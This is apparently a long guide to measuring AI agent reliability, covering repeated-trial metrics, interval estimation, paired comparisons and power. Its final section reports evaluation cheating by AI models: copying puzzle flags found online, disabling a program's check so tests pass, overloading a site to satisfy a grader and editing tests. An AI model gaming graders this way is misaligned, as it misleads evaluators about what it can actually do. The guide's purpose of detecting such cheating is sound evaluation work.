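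*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The study divided the tasks into four groups by how long a person would need to complete them. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, for 23,392 completed trials. In the standard harness, average pass@1 fell from 76.3% on tasks of up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks of two hours or more.

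| Model | Pass@1, up to 5 minutes | Pass@1, 2 hours or more |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% (1st) | 66.7% (4th) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% (joint 2nd) | 82.8% (1st) |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% (6th) | 34.3% (8th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% (7th) | 54.5% (6th) |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% (8th) | 55.6% (5th) |

The paper calls the order on short tasks the capability ranking and the order on very long tasks the reliability ranking. Both use pass@1, so comparing them shows which models' success rates drop least as tasks get longer, but doesn't measure which models repeat their successes. Some of the movement between the rankings is also noise. The top four models on short tasks were within two points of each other, with margins of error of four or five points, so GLM's first place means little. The gap between Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B is more convincing because it grew from about one point on short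 tasks to 20 points on very long ones.

The type of work mattered as much as the length. Scores, which gave partial credit, fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Human working time was a poor guide to an agent's workload. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed as few as four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of similar length needed 15 to 25.

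Khanal and colleagues also conclude that success falls faster than compounding predicts. Their calculation treats a medium task as two short tasks in a row and a long task, which takes 30 minutes to two hours, as four. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so its predicted success rate on long tasks is 0.758⁴ = 33%, but it scored 22.2%. In their full results, however, success falls more slowly than the same calculation predicts for eight of the ten models. Mistral 24B, for example, scored 62.6% on long tasks, compared with a predicted 29.5%.

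The second harness gave the agent a notepad for recording what it learned. This harness did not improve any model's results on long tasks and made six models' results worse, perhaps because writing and rereading notes used up steps and space. Both harnesses stopped a run once the model had read a set amount of text, which could explain some of the failures on long tasks.

### The Princeton framework

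Rabanser and colleagues define reliability more broadly, based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They divide it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measure these with twelve metrics on a scale from 0 to 1.

*Consistency* means that repeated runs under the same conditions turn out alike. The main metric uses p̂, the agent's observed success rate on one task:

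outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

A task's consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Four successes in five runs score 0.36. An earlier version of the formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's results page, explains the correction. Other consistency metrics compare the agent's actions and the time and money it used.

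An agent can score high on consistency and still do poor work. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds 16.7% of the time but has an outcome consistency of 0.80, because it mostly fails the same tasks repeatedly. The metric also depends on accuracy more than it is meant to. An agent that succeeds in 95% of runs cannot score below 0.81, while one that succeeds in half of them can score close to 0.

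*Robustness* means that performance holds up when conditions change:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / accuracy under normal conditions, capped at 1

If rewording the customers' requests lowered version A's score from 70% to 63%, its robustness to wording would be 63/70, or 0.9. This ratio compares only the totals, so an agent that failed ten tasks it had passed before the rewording but passed ten others for the first time would still score 1.

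*Predictability* concerns the agent's own estimate of its success, which it gives as a number from 0 to 100 after each task. The calibration metric sorts the runs into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's confidence with its results:

calibration = 1 − sum over groups of (share of runs × |success rate − average confidence|)

Suppose the refund agent reports 90% confidence in half its runs and succeeds in 70% of them, and reports 60% confidence in the other half and succeeds in 50%. Its calibration is 1 − (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.85. An agent that always reports 70% confidence and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but staff can't use its confidence to decide which refunds to check, because it is the same for good and bad refunds. A separate metric, discrimination, measures how often a successful run has higher confidence than a failed one.

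*Safety* combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how serious the consequences are:

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as the mean of three dimensions and leave out the fourth, safety, because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that causes the worst kind of harm in 1% of runs still scores 0.99 on safety.

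### What the Princeton study found

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, whose questions require web searches, files and calculations, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known faults. Each model ran every task five times, with randomness at the lowest setting where the model allowed it. In further tests, Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task five ways in the style of hurried users, renamed data fields, changed date formats, and injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 20%.

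Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Some of the contrast between accuracy and reliability comes from their scales, because even an agent that fails most tasks scores near 0.7 on reliability and has much less room to improve. Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

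The separate dimensions are more informative than the overall score. Outcome consistency remained modest, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more. Calibration improved clearly in recent models, but discrimination improved only on τ-bench. The newest models also broke fewer rules, though incorrect charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

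Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and that they tested only one harness on each. A language model judged the safety violations, and the choice of metrics is partly subjective. Setting randomness to the minimum may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

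A sceptic could argue that these extra measurements are unnecessary. An agent that always succeeds is consistent, and it can be fully confident every time and still be right. On this view, developers should make agents more capable, and reliability will follow.

Rabanser and colleagues accept the argument only at 100% accuracy. Current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and developers keep writing harder tasks. Two agents can have the same accuracy even if one fails a fixed set of tasks, which its owner can identify and stop assigning to it, while the other fails different tasks on each run.

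There is good evidence that capability and reliability often rise together. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents three times on each case, asking them to find the root cause of a system failure. Replacing a weaker model, Luna, with a stronger one, Sol, raised the share of cases solved at least once by only two to seven percentage points, but cut the share solved in some runs and not others from 32–36% to 7–8%. The stronger model's main advantage was that it solved cases more consistently. On Princeton's tracker, the six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable.

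A more capable model will usually be more reliable, but a team choosing between two good agents cannot judge their reliability from their average success. GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth on pass@1 but second on pass^20, and the two models in *AeroCopilotBench* with nearly equal averages differ by six tasks in how many they passed every time.

Another objection is that reliability can be undesirable. For example, a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time isn't very useful. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and advise teams to weight or drop dimensions of reliability according to the job.

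### Changing the wording, the tools and the format

Customers may word a request differently from the test's author, and tools sometimes fail. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) studied both problems with 20 simulated tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The changes to the wording included synonyms, irrelevant details and corrections halfway through. With the strongest changes, the success rate of agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 96.9% (155 of 160 runs) to 88.1% (141 of 160). Agents built on GPT-4o showed a similar fall.

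Gupta also injected one type of fault at a time. Rate limits, where a tool refuses a call because it has received too many, produced the lowest success rate, 93.75%, compared with 98.75% for timeouts. Those rates correspond to five failures and one failure in 80 runs each, so the order of the fault types is uncertain. Gupta writes in the introduction that single-run scores overestimate reliability by 20–40%, but the measured success rate fell by about 13 points even with rewording and faults combined. Both models date from 2024, and two runs per setting provide little evidence about consistency.

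In the Princeton study, most agents scored close to 1 for robustness to faults, and the models differed more in their robustness to changes in wording. The fault test was milder than its 20% fault rate suggests, because the software retried each faulty call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries failed 10.5% of the time, so only about 2% of all calls reached the agent as failures.

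Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, found almost the reverse pattern. Their two agents, one built on GPT-5-mini and one on Kimi-K2, mostly withstood rewording but struggled when the environment changed. In a software repair test, the Kimi-K2 agent's accuracy fell to 25% when it had to fetch the bug description from an issue tracker instead of reading it in the instructions. In another test, its accuracy fell to 0.1% when it had to write its function calls in XML instead of JSON, two common data formats. It produced broken XML, although identical calls in JSON succeeded.

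Rabanser and colleagues renamed fields and reformatted dates, and their software translated the agent's calls back into the original names. Raj and colleagues instead changed where the agent had to look and what it had to write. Calling an agent "robust to changes in the environment" therefore means little without a list of the changes, and a team should test its agent against the changes it expects.

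For the shop, the most useful fault to test may be a refund call that times out after the refund has gone through. An agent that retries without first looking up the order pays the customer $76 for a $38 kettle. The shop's existing grader can detect this error because it requires exactly one refund.

### Comparing runs without an answer key

Repeated runs can also be informative without being graded. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran 19 office-style tasks ten times on each of six models and compared the 1,140 transcripts. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 for similarity and the inputs to those tools scored 0.69. Among pairs of runs that diverged, 60% did so within the first two steps. Vague requests such as "What should I focus on this week?" produced more variation than precise ones.

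Agents were correct more often when their tool sequences were stable. Combinations of task and model with a tool-sequence similarity of at least 0.90 were correct 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the rest. Variation in the inputs had no clear relation to success. Yagubyan proposes using tool-sequence similarity as a warning sign that is easy to compute and needs no answer key.

The study's design partly creates this link, because its grading rules required the agent to call particular tools, so a run that skipped one both changed the sequence and failed. Harder tasks could also cause both variation and errors. The shop should be especially careful with the finding about inputs. Whether the agent searches for "Alice" or "alice" makes no difference, but the refund amount is also an input, and two runs that call the same tools in the same order can refund $38 to one customer and $83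 to the next.

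## Decide how many tasks and runs are enough

Version B's six-point lead comes from one trial per version on each of 100 tasks. The lead could be luck, because either version may have had an unusually good or bad run, or the team may have picked tasks that happen to suit B. Repeating the trials reduces the first kind of luck, but only adding more tasks can reduce the second.

### The same tasks or new ones

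NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. *Benchmark accuracy* is the success rate on the tasks in the test set, which matters for checking whether the agent would score the same if rerun on them. *Generalized accuracy* is the success rate across all similar tasks, including those not yet written. The shop mainly needs generalized accuracy because next month's customers will make requests that aren't in the test set.

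The *standard error* of a score is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side gives an approximate 95% confidence interval, so called because a sound method of calculating such intervals captures the true value 95% of the time. For n tasks with K trials each, the standard error for generalized accuracy follows from this formula:

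standard error² = between-task variance / n + within-task variance / (n × K)

Between-task variance measures how much the tasks differ in their true success rates. Within-task variance measures how much the result of one task changes from run to run. A task with success rate p has a within-task variance of p(1 − p), and the formula uses the average of this value over tasks.

The earlier agent always passes half of its 100 tasks and passes each of the others 40% of the time. Every task's pass rate is 30 points from the agent's 70% average, so the between-task variance is 0.3² = 0.09. The within-task variance is 0 for half the tasks and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for the rest, or 0.12 on average.

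| Trials per task | Standard error for new tasks | Standard error for the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 points | 3.5 points |
| 5 | 3.4 points | 1.5 points |
| Unlimited | 3.0 points | 0 |

The last column leaves out the between-task term because the tasks stay the same. For new tasks, the standard error never falls below 3.0 points, no matter how often the team reruns the set, because another hundred tasks might include more or fewer hard ones.

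With one trial per task, the two variances always add up to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for an agent with a 70% average, so the shop can use the simpler formula √(p(1 − p)/n) for version A without knowing which tasks are unreliable. This gives a standard error of 4.6 points and an interval from about 61% to 79%. NIST points out that these intervals are too wide for benchmark accuracy, because the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty to it.

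All of this assumes the tasks are a random sample of the requests the team cares about. The shop chose its capability tasks because they are hard, so the interval applies to similarly hard requests, not to refunds in general.

If the shop can run 500 trials, it should spread them over as many tasks as it has. For the agent in the table, 500 tasks run once give a standard error of 2.0 points, compared with 3.4 for 100 tasks run five times. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) derives the general rule that, for a fixed number of trials, more tasks always give a more precise average. But the rule doesn't account for the work of writing tasks, and a good task needs a reference solution and a tested grader. The team also needs repeated runs to estimate pass^k.

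A short pilot can show how much repeats would help. Mustahsan and colleagues use the intraclass correlation, which is the between-task share of the total variance:

intraclass correlation = between-task variance / (between-task variance + within-task variance)

For the example agent, differences between tasks account for 0.09/0.21, or 0.43, of the variance in scores. On GAIA, this share ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest level to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. Repeating the trials can remove up to 70% of the variance of the average score when the share is 0.30, but at most 23% when it is 0.77, where the money is better spent on new tasks.

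### How much scores move when nothing changes

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured run noise on SWE-bench Verified, a screened set of 500 SWE-bench tasks. They combined three open-weight models with two harnesses and two randomness settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on every task, for a total of 60,000 trials. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation of a combination's run scores ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

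The variance formula predicts noise of this size. If the agent from the table above were run on 500 tasks, its standard error across reruns would be √(0.12/500), also 1.5 points.

Lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, did not remove the noise. At temperature zero the model should always pick the most likely word, but hardware rounding and the way servers group requests can still change the result. For Qwen3-32B in one of the harnesses, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 points at the recommended temperature to 1.2 at zero. In one task, two of this model's runs at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens (word fragments). One run continued with "Let me search", looked in a single file, put its repair in the wrong place and failed. The other continued with "Let me check", searched the whole directory and succeeded.

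Setting the temperature to zero can also change what the team is measuring. DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero in the same harness. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. At zero, the model may always pass a task it used to pass 60% of the time and always fail one it used to pass 40% of the time. The variance between runs then becomes variance between tasks, which rerunning the same tasks can't reduce.

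Bjarnason and colleagues used the median noise level to calculate how many runs are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between agents. Detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent. A one-point improvement takes about 36, or about 18,000 trials per agent, since each run covers 500 tasks. These figures apply only to accuracy on the benchmark. A team that wants to claim a one-point improvement on software repair in general must also account for the uncertainty from the choice of those 500 tasks.

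*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) followed the study's recommendations but used a single coding task, with 52 runs per setup. This design can measure differences between setups on that task precisely, but not how they would compare on other tasks.

### Trials and tasks that are not independent

The most common way to make a score look too precise is to count every trial as a separate task. For 100 tasks run five times, √(p(1 − p)/500) gives a standard error of 2.0 points instead of the correct 3.4. Mustahsan and colleagues print this formula as their standard error, although they warn against pooling individual trials in the same paper. Miller's remedy is to average the trials for each task, then calculate the standard error from the 100 averages.

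Tasks can also be related to each other. Suppose the shop's 100 tasks are really 20 situations, each written in five wordings, and the agent either passes or fails all five wordings of a situation. The set then contains only 20 independent results, and the standard error for a 70% score is 10.2 points, not 4.6. Real sets usually fall between this case and full independence. *Clustered standard errors* account for this by adding a term for how strongly the results within each group are correlated. In DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, three times the 0.44 from the ordinary formula.

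Another solution is to resample whole groups. In *FLYAOC*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) test agents on finding facts about fruit-fly genes in scientific papers. Their benchmark has 1,479 verified facts but only 100 genes, and facts about the same gene often come from the same papers. To calculate an interval, they repeatedly draw 100 genes at random, allowing repeats, and measure how much the score changes.

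Faults in the test setup can make otherwise unrelated trials fail together. Anthropic gives the example of several trials failing because the machine has too little memory. If the shop's test database goes down for ten minutes, the twenty trials that fail during that time count as one event.

These mistakes appear widespread. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing that found standard errors 40 to 60% too small in typical evaluations of language models. Free software, such as the Python library described in *evalci* (2026), now calculates clustered standard errors, but the team still has to record which tasks belong together.

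### Intervals for small sets

The rule of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation fails when there are few tasks or the score is close to 0% or 100%. For an agent that passes 19 of 20 tasks, the interval extends to 105%. For one that passes 60 of 60, the standard error is zero, which wrongly implies that 60 tasks are enough to prove the agent never fails.

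| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact (Clopper–Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 61.0–79.0% | 60.4–78.1% | 60.0–78.8% |
| 19 of 20 | 85.4–104.6% | 76.4–99.1% | 75.1–99.9% |
| 60 of 60 | 100–100% | 94.0–100% | 94.0–100% |

The exact method gives the range of true success rates under which a result at least as high as the observed one, and a result at least as low, would each occur at least 2.5% of the time. The Wilson interval is an approximation that avoids the faults of the simple formula.

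Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such methods on simulated results with a known true success rate. The usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 tasks, and less often with fewer. Resampling the results, a popular alternative, also gave intervals that were too narrow. They recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which starts by treating all success rates as equally likely and updates on the results. The exact interval is safe but usually wider than necessary.

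Miller recommends the central limit theorem for evaluations with a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands. For the shop's score of 70 out of 100, all the methods give results within about a point of each other, so the choice of method hardly matters. The choice does matter a great deal for a regression suite, because scores there are close to 100%.

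For a test without failures there is a shortcut, the *rule of three*. An agent that fails a share f of tasks has a (1 − f)ⁿ chance of getting through n of them without a failure. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for f gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 60 tasks, f is 4.9%. A version that passed the shop's regression suite could still fail nearly one in twenty similar requests. (The table's upper limit is 6% because the exact interval leaves 2.5% on each side, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% on one side.) To support a claim that the agent fails less than 1% of the time, the shop would need about 300 different tasks without a failure. Running the same 60 tasks five times without a failure would not be enough, because those runs contain only 60 different requests.

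### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

The shop ran both versions on the same 100 tasks and kept the result of each one:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 63 | 7 |
| A fails | 13 | 17 |

If the team compared only the totals, 70% and 76%, the standard error of the difference would be 6.3 points. A *paired comparison* uses the difference on each task. Both versions pass the easy tasks and fail the hardest, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out, and the standard error falls to 4.4 points with the same trials. The 95% interval for B's lead is still wide, from about −3 to +15 points.

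McNemar's test uses only the tasks that one version passed and the other failed. If A and B were equally good, each of these 20 tasks would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The exact test calculates the probability that 20 tosses would split 13 to 7 or more unevenly, in either direction. This probability, the *p-value*, is about 0.26. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05, so B's lead is not significant.

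A p-value of 0.26 means that two equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven about 26% of the time. It is not the probability that the versions are equally good. To get the probability that B is better, the team needs a Bayesian calculation. If the team assumes beforehand that B is equally likely to win any share of the disagreements, the 13–7 split puts the probability that B is better at about 90%. That might be enough to choose B if switching takes no money or effort and the regression and adversarial results are acceptable, but it is weak support for a public claim that B is the better agent.

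McNemar's test also requires at least six disagreements for a significant result. If all m disagreements favour the same agent, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)ᵐ, which is 0.06 for five disagreements and 0.03 for six. The smallest lead that can be significant on n tasks is therefore 6/n. On 100 tasks that is six points, which was B's lead, but a lead that small is significant only if A won no tasks that B lost. A won seven, so B would have needed to win 18 that A lost, for a lead of 11 points.

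The shop can learn more by running version A twice and comparing the results. *A Calibrated Instrument* includes a check of this kind, in which any difference must be noise. If version A were the agent that passes half its tasks only 40% of the time, its two runs would disagree on about 24 tasks. Run noise alone could then explain the 20 disagreements between A and B.

In that case more runs would help, even on the same tasks. For two agents like this one, run noise alone gives the difference a standard error of 4.9 points with one run per task and 2.2 points with five. McNemar's test uses a single pass or fail per task from each agent, so with repeated runs the team should instead average each version's results on each task and calculate the standard error of the mean of the 100 differences.

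### How large a difference a test can detect

A test that is too small will usually miss a real improvement. *Power* is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size, and evaluators commonly aim for 80%. With the usual threshold of 0.05, Miller's formula for a paired comparison becomes:

tasks needed = 7.85 × variance of the task-by-task differences / difference²

The variance in the shop's results is 0.196. Detecting a true six-point lead would take about 430 tasks with one run each, and a three-point lead more than 1,700. If B really is six points better, a hundred-task comparison will show a significant difference at most about a quarter of the time. The team should do this calculation before it runs the test, using the variance from an earlier comparison and the smallest difference that would change its decision.

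When writing more tasks is impractical, repeated runs can recover some of the statistical power. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one to ten answers per question lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repeats help less and less because they don't reduce how much the difference between the agents varies from question to question.

Public leaderboards often rank agents more finely than their data allow. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) reanalysed results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent runs on many benchmarks. They call a pair of runs unresolved if McNemar's test, corrected for the number of comparisons, shows no significant difference.

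| Benchmark | Tasks | Smallest gap the test can detect | Gap needed for 80% power | Unresolved pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 307 | 2.0 points | 6.6 points | 21.9% |
| GAIA | 165 | 3.6 points | 13.3 points | 32.4% |
| τ-bench airline | 50 | 12.0 points | 30.2 points | 79.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 48 | 12.5 points | 20.7 points | 40.1% |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 18.2 points | 22.8 points | 100% |

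The two columns of gaps do not include the correction, which would make them larger. On AssistantBench, the best and worst runs were 15.2 points apart, so no pair of runs could have differed significantly.

The findings matter most to someone deciding whether to pay for a better agent. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the top-scoring run cost $170.78. A run that cost $34.16 scored 14.6 points lower, but 48 tasks were too few to establish that the more expensive run was more accurate. Srinivasan and Menzies also ranked the runs by cost, kept only those that scored higher than every cheaper run, and compared each with the next more expensive one. Across seven benchmarks, 27 of the 35 comparisons could not establish that the more expensive run was more accurate.

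An unresolved difference may still be large. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the 90% interval excluded differences of more than ten points for only 4.8% of pairs. A buyer who reads "no significant difference" as "just as good" could give up a lot of accuracy to save money. To show that two agents are practically equal, an evaluator has to choose an acceptable margin in advance and run enough tasks for the whole interval to fit inside it.

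### Many comparisons and the best of many runs

At a significance threshold of 0.05, an average of one in twenty comparisons between equally good agents will produce a false alarm. If a team makes twenty independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The same problem arises when a team tries twenty rewrites of an agent's instructions, or splits one result by product, language and customer type until something looks significant.

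The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons, so with twenty comparisons a p-value must be below 0.0025. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it hides many real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and aims to keep false alarms to an average of 5% of the significant results. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × rank / number of comparisons, and counts that result and all those ranked before it as significant. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, 36.9% of pairs were unresolved without correction, 40.1% with Benjamini–Hochberg and 62.6% with Bonferroni.

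Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) report 138 comparisons in *CatchBench*, a benchmark for tools that look for failures in agents' records, each with its own 95% interval. They state that they did not correct for multiple comparisons, which leaves the correction to the reader. On average, about seven of 138 such intervals will miss the true value, and someone who quotes only the most striking comparison is likely to pick one of those seven.

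Reporting only the best run causes a similar error. If the agent with a true average of 70% makes ten runs on the same 100 tasks, the best run will score about 75% on average, which overstates the agent's performance by about five points.

Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, tested methods that automate this selection. A program writes new instructions, skills or other additions for an agent, tests the candidates and keeps those that score higher, often over many rounds. The researchers followed two methods through eight runs each on Terminal-Bench. The agents improved by 6.9 to 9.0 points on the scores used for selection. When the researchers retested the same agents with eight trials per task, the change was between −3.2 and +0.4 points.

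The pool of 100 candidate skills contained real improvements, since picking the best one for each task gave about 3.3 points more than luck alone would have produced. But selection by a single trial preferred the better of two candidates only 49.7% of the time, no better than a coin toss. These selection results come from one benchmark, and selection would be easier with cleaner tests or larger improvements.

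Published comparisons between such methods have the same weakness. Across 171 results in nine papers, the new method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of the results came with an estimate of its variance, and only six averaged over more than one run of the method. Zeng and colleagues calculated how many runs per method would give an 80% chance of detecting a true 3.4-point lead:

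| Benchmark | Runs needed per method |
|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | About 5 |
| OfficeQA | About 10 |
| ALFWorld | About 19 |
| Terminal-Bench | About 23 |

Each of these runs has to repeat the whole improvement process, because a method produces a different agent each time. Testing one finished agent 23 times would measure only that agent's performance. With one run per method on Terminal-Bench, the highest-scoring of four methods was actually the best 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess.

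For a single agent, the remedy is to retest the version chosen as best with new trials, preferably on tasks not used to choose it, and report only the new score.

### The dispute over small starter sets

Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and not to wait until they have hundreds. Miller, by contrast, suggests that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which the aim is to detect a three-point difference. The table shows what sets of different sizes can establish with one run per task:

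| Tasks | Exact 95% interval for a score of 70% | Smallest gap McNemar's test can detect |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46–88% | 30 points |
| 50 | 55–82% | 12 points |
| 100 | 60–79% | 6 points |
| 500 | 66–74% | 1.2 points |
| 1,000 | 67–73% | 0.6 points |

Anthropic's reason is that changes to an agent early in development often have large, obvious effects. Suppose a prototype of the refund agent passes 8 of 20 tasks because it often fails to look up the order. After a fix it passes 16, including all of the original eight. The eight tasks whose results changed all went from fail to pass, which gives a p-value of 0.008, so twenty tasks were enough. A small set is also useful for finding faults, which requires no statistics. One transcript in which the agent pays a refund without asking the customer to confirm is enough reason to fix the agent.

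The same set is nearly useless once the agent works well and each change improves it by only a few points. On 20 tasks, a five-point improvement is one more pass. Anthropic acknowledges that mature agents may need larger and harder sets to detect smaller effects, so the dispute is mostly about when a team should expand its set. The shop has reached that point, because its 100 tasks cannot show whether B is better than A, even though they are twice the largest starter set.

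Tasks drawn from real failures also bias comparisons, because an agent's results vary by chance from run to run. Suppose an agent that passes a task 40% of the time fails it once with a customer, and the team adds the task to the set. If the team then makes a change that has no effect, the new version will still pass the task 40% of the time, and a pass will look like a fix. The team should therefore run both the old and new versions afresh on such tasks and exclude the original failures from the comparison.

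## Check that the agent earned its score

More tasks and more runs make a score more precise, but they don't show how the agent got it. Some agents pass by looking up the answer or by changing the test. Their scores then reflect their ability to cheat as well as their ability to do the task, no matter how many times a team runs them.

Evaluators define *cheating*, or *reward hacking*, in different ways. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, covers shortcuts that go outside the task's scope or break its explicit rules. NIST's broader definition for evaluations includes any solution that violates the evaluator's intent, even if the agent broke no rule and could not have known better.

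Suppose an agent has to repair an old bug in a public software library. It downloads the current version, in which the maintainers have already fixed the bug, and copies their repair. The instructions didn't forbid this, but the evaluator wanted to know how the agent handles bugs that nobody has fixed yet, and a copied repair is no evidence of that. NIST adds that such shortcuts make comparisons unfair, because an agent that keeps to the intent of the task can score lower than one that doesn't.

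### How an agent passes without doing the task

CAISI, the centre at NIST that evaluates AI models, reviewed transcripts of its own evaluations in 2025 and found two kinds of cheating. In *solution contamination*, the agent gets information it would not have in the situation the test imitates. In *grader gaming*, the agent satisfies the grader without doing what the evaluator wanted.

The internet is a common source of answers for agents. Cybench is a benchmark of hacking puzzles from past competitions, each hiding a secret string called a flag. Competitors posted walkthroughs of many puzzles, and some agents found these pages and copied the flag. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by a research institute concerned with AI risk, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the answers online and decoded them. Answers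 can also be inside the test environment. CAISI found it had left one flag in a configuration file that agents could open. In software-repair tasks, the project's stored history may include the later fix.

If the answers were in the model's training data, the agent may reproduce them instead of working them out. The transcript can still look normal, and an audit of the agent's actions won't reveal the problem.

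Grader gaming ranges from narrow tricks to outright tampering. In one task that CAISI reviewed, o4-mini had to fix a bug that triggered an internal check in a program. The model disabled the check instead of fixing the bug, and the tests passed. On CVE-Bench, GPT-4o was supposed to bring down a website through a particular security flaw but overloaded it instead, and the grader checked only whether the site had stopped responding. An agent may also try to extract the hidden tests and fit its work to them, or to alter the program that reports the result.

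The refund agent could cheat too. If the shop stored each task's expected result in the test database, the agent might find the correct refund while searching for an order and pass without applying the refund policy.

### How often agents cheat

CAISI searched its old logs for cheating with a tool based on a language model. The tool reported few successful cases, and people confirmed each one. On Cybench, GPT-5 used online answers to solve puzzles in three instances and o3 did so in one. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, run once per model, o3 twice used newer code to find the repair, and o4-mini passed five tasks with changes that satisfied the tests but would not work as real repairs.

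Failed attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, but this never worked. Several models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, which also failed because the harness restores the original tests before grading. CAISI warns that its tool may have missed cases, and the logs come from models that are now more than a year old.

The security company Dreadnode found far more cheating on the same benchmark. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models web search tools and 23 medium-difficulty Cybench puzzles. Each model attempted each puzzle once under each of three sets of instructions, producing 1,518 transcripts. The researchers excluded 23 transcripts because one model had stopped almost immediately under one set of instructions.

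| Instructions about cheating | Passed | Passed without cheating | Tried to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 26.1% | 33.0% |
| A request to solve the puzzle legitimately | 42.2% | 36.0% | 18.6% |
| A list of banned actions and a threat of automatic failure | 36.6% | 34.4% | 8.5% |

The often-quoted gap between pass rates of 41.5% and 26.1% comes only from the 506 runs without instructions about cheating. Of the 210 passes in those runs, 78 involved cheating, nearly all of it by searching the web for solutions. The agents' instructions didn't forbid this, and many users would have regarded it as ordinary research, although it was cheating by NIST's definition.

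The score after removing cheated passes is a poor estimate of what the agents could do, because an agent that looks up an answer may also have been able to work it out. Without instructions to solve the puzzles legitimately, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19, only eight of them cleanly. With those instructions, it passed 20, all cleanly, so its raw score was the better guide to its ability. Across all models, clean passes rose to 36.0% with the instructions, which suggests that cheating raised the average score by about six points, not the 15 that Kouremetis and colleagues treat as inflation.

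Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four puzzles out of 23 by chance. Opus 4.8's change from eight clean passes to 20 is well outside that range, but many smaller differences between models are not.

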